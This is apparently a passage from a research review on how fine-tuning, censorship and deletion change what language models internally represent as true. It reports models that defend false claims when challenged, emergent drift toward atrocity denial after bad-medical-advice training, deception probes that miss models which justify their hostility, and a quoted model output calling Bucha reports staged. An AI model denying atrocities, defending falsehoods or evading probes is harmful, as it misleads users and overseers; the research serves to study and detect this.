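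They scored statements with a truth probe on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also challenged the model's false claims by saying that many experts disagreed, and asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table shows three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
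|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but its internal scores for the character's false beliefs barely changed. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Instructing the model to play a character also produced convincing role-play with little change in the hidden states.

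Training on bad medical advice had a larger effect, and it affected claims unrelated to medicine. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The test set included a claim that Mao's campaigns made China prosperous without significant cost. The training data contained no history, so the shift came from something more general than learning new facts. Scores for plainly false statements, such as one making Paris the capital of Germany, rose by only 0.01.

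Some of the figures in the table are not directly comparable. The figure for deeper character training matches one that Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere describe as the difference from a set of control statements, measured at an earlier layer. The 56 percent figure covers all 13 kinds of statement in the medical-advice test, which include simple factual errors as well as historical statements. That model defended its falsehoods at high rates in every category, so the result partly reflects a general tendency not to back down.

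Training can also rotate the truth direction. The cosine between the probes before and after the medical-advice training was only 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. When they used the original probe instead, the rise for denials of atrocities was 0.48 rather than 0.29. Refitting the probe therefore doesn't explain the rise, but the size of the rise depends on the probe, so a study of censorship should report results from both.

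These results seem to conflict with those of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, whose models misbehaved most when the truth still outranked the falsehood in their internal scores. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the misbehaving model's scores moved towards the falsehoods, but these were claims that never appeared in the training, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact they had trained the model to deny. A censored model could likewise keep the truth about one event while its representation of others shifts.

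### When a probe finds no conflict

Many probes for deception rely on a conflict between what a model represents and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two small models to be hostile in the same way on one subject. One learned only the hostile reply, while the other learned to first justify the hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96 percent of the time, the second 21 percent, and the original, helpful model 33 percent.

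Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values. They therefore detect nothing in a model that has learned to treat its behaviour as justified. The same would apply to a model that had learned an official account together with arguments for it. If a probe does not flag an answer, the answer could be true, or the model could represent a falsehood as true. Casademunt and colleagues' probe flagged most of Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers. Such a flag is more informative than the absence of one, provided that the probe does not also flag truthful answers on the same subject.

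The experiment is weaker evidence that the second model had come to believe its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, a related probe flagged the model every time, so the result depended on the model's exact wording. The task was also artificial, and the models had only 4 and 7 billion parameters.

### Deleting the Bucha massacre

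Deliberate deletion tests the opposite case, in which a model can no longer produce the fact at all. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tried to delete several political events from language models. One was the massacre in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where the bodies of civilians came to light after Russian troops withdrew in 2022. The method has three steps:

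1. The model reads 100 texts about Bucha and 100 about related events. The difference between the average hidden states gives a direction for Bucha.
2. The researchers look for the attention heads whose output is most similar to this direction.
3. While the model runs, they multiply the output of those heads by zero or a very small number.

They then checked whether the model could still name the town. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

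| Test | What the prompt asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The missing place name in a sentence about the massacre | 92.3 | 1.3 |
| Paraphrase | The location of mass civilian deaths in an occupied Kyiv suburb | 87.6 | 3.2 |
| Indirect | For example, a town beginning with B that people associate with civilian casualties | 91.8 | 4.8 |

The model still completed 98 percent of unrelated sentences correctly, such as one about the capital of France. When asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, it described a town in Lower Austria with an eighth-century castle. Frank's altered Qwen3-8B similarly confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

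Gerard and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned a community's point of view would keep it after losing the facts. They had tuned some models on posts that Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers wrote before the massacre, and had only instructed others to take the Russian or Ukrainian side. After the deletion, they asked the models to react to reports of crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed Ukrainian town. They sorted the answers by type, such as claims that someone had staged the event, and compared the mix of types with the mix in real posts. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

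For Russian posts about Bucha, the tuned models scored 0.11 after the deletion, close to the 0.08 scored by models with their knowledge intact. Models tuned to neither side scored 0.46. One published output from a tuned model called the reports an orchestrated provocation and suggested that much of the footage could be staged.

A model can therefore generate fluent denials of a massacre even when it is almost unable to give the location. Steered answers about Tiananmen or Xinjiang are likewise no evidence that a Chinese model encodes the facts those answers deny.

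### Tests for a claim of removal

The method used in the Bucha experiment is closer to very effective masking than to actual removal. The weights stayed the same, and restoring the attention heads to full strength would bring the answers back. The method also left the feed-forward layers, the other main component of the network, untouched. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the knowledge was completely eliminated.

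Research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make trained models forget chosen material, uses a stricter standard. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without that material. A model trained without any text about Bucha would assign a true sentence about the massacre roughly as low a probability as a similar sentence about an invented massacre, but it would not avoid the subject.

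Such a comparison can easily mislead if it tests only the phrasings used in unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that matched a reference model never trained on the facts when tested on those phrasings. On new paraphrases, the models still gave the supposedly forgotten facts higher probability than the reference did, by an average of 2.82 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of about 17. Gerard and colleagues used paraphrases and indirect questions, which address this problem, but they counted correct answers rather than comparing probabilities with a reference.

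Hidden states can also retain content that no longer appears in the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested unlearning methods on three benchmarks by training a decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten content. The methods had mostly suppressed the content in the output without erasing it from the hidden states. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to the weights of a very small model cut its recall of a memorised text from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but a probe for memorisation still scored 1.000. Such a probe detects only a trace, so a decoder that recovers the content is better evidence that the model retains it. Gerard and colleagues did not probe the hidden states after their deletion.

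Further training is a third way for a fact to return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes how fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring the forgotten content back. If the new data does not contain the fact, this is a form of elicitation. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also study how knowledge can persist after unlearning and resurface with fine-tuning. They use two-layer networks small enough that they can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights.

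The amount of training also matters. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights gradually from their original values to their unlearned ones. The model stopped reproducing the exact wording before it lost the underlying knowledge. Light tuning might therefore mask a fact that much heavier tuning would remove, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

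Finally, deleting a fact should leave neighbouring facts intact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that methods acting directly on the weights made models forget across different phrasings but also damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep. If the deleted fact is the Bucha massacre, a question about the capital of France is too distant a control. Questions about other Ukrainian towns would show whether the model had lost only the massacre or a larger part of its knowledge of the war.

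The best candidates for facts removed from a Chinese model are the 20 percent of reference facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still contradicted after honesty fine-tuning. If its base version held those facts, researchers could try to recover them with new paraphrases, decoders at every layer and further training on unrelated data. Nobody outside Alibaba can retrain the model without the censored material, so researchers could use invented events as a substitute for facts it never learned. Removal would be the more likely explanation if none of the other methods recovered the facts and true sentences about a real dissident scored no higher relative to false alternatives than sentences about an invented one.
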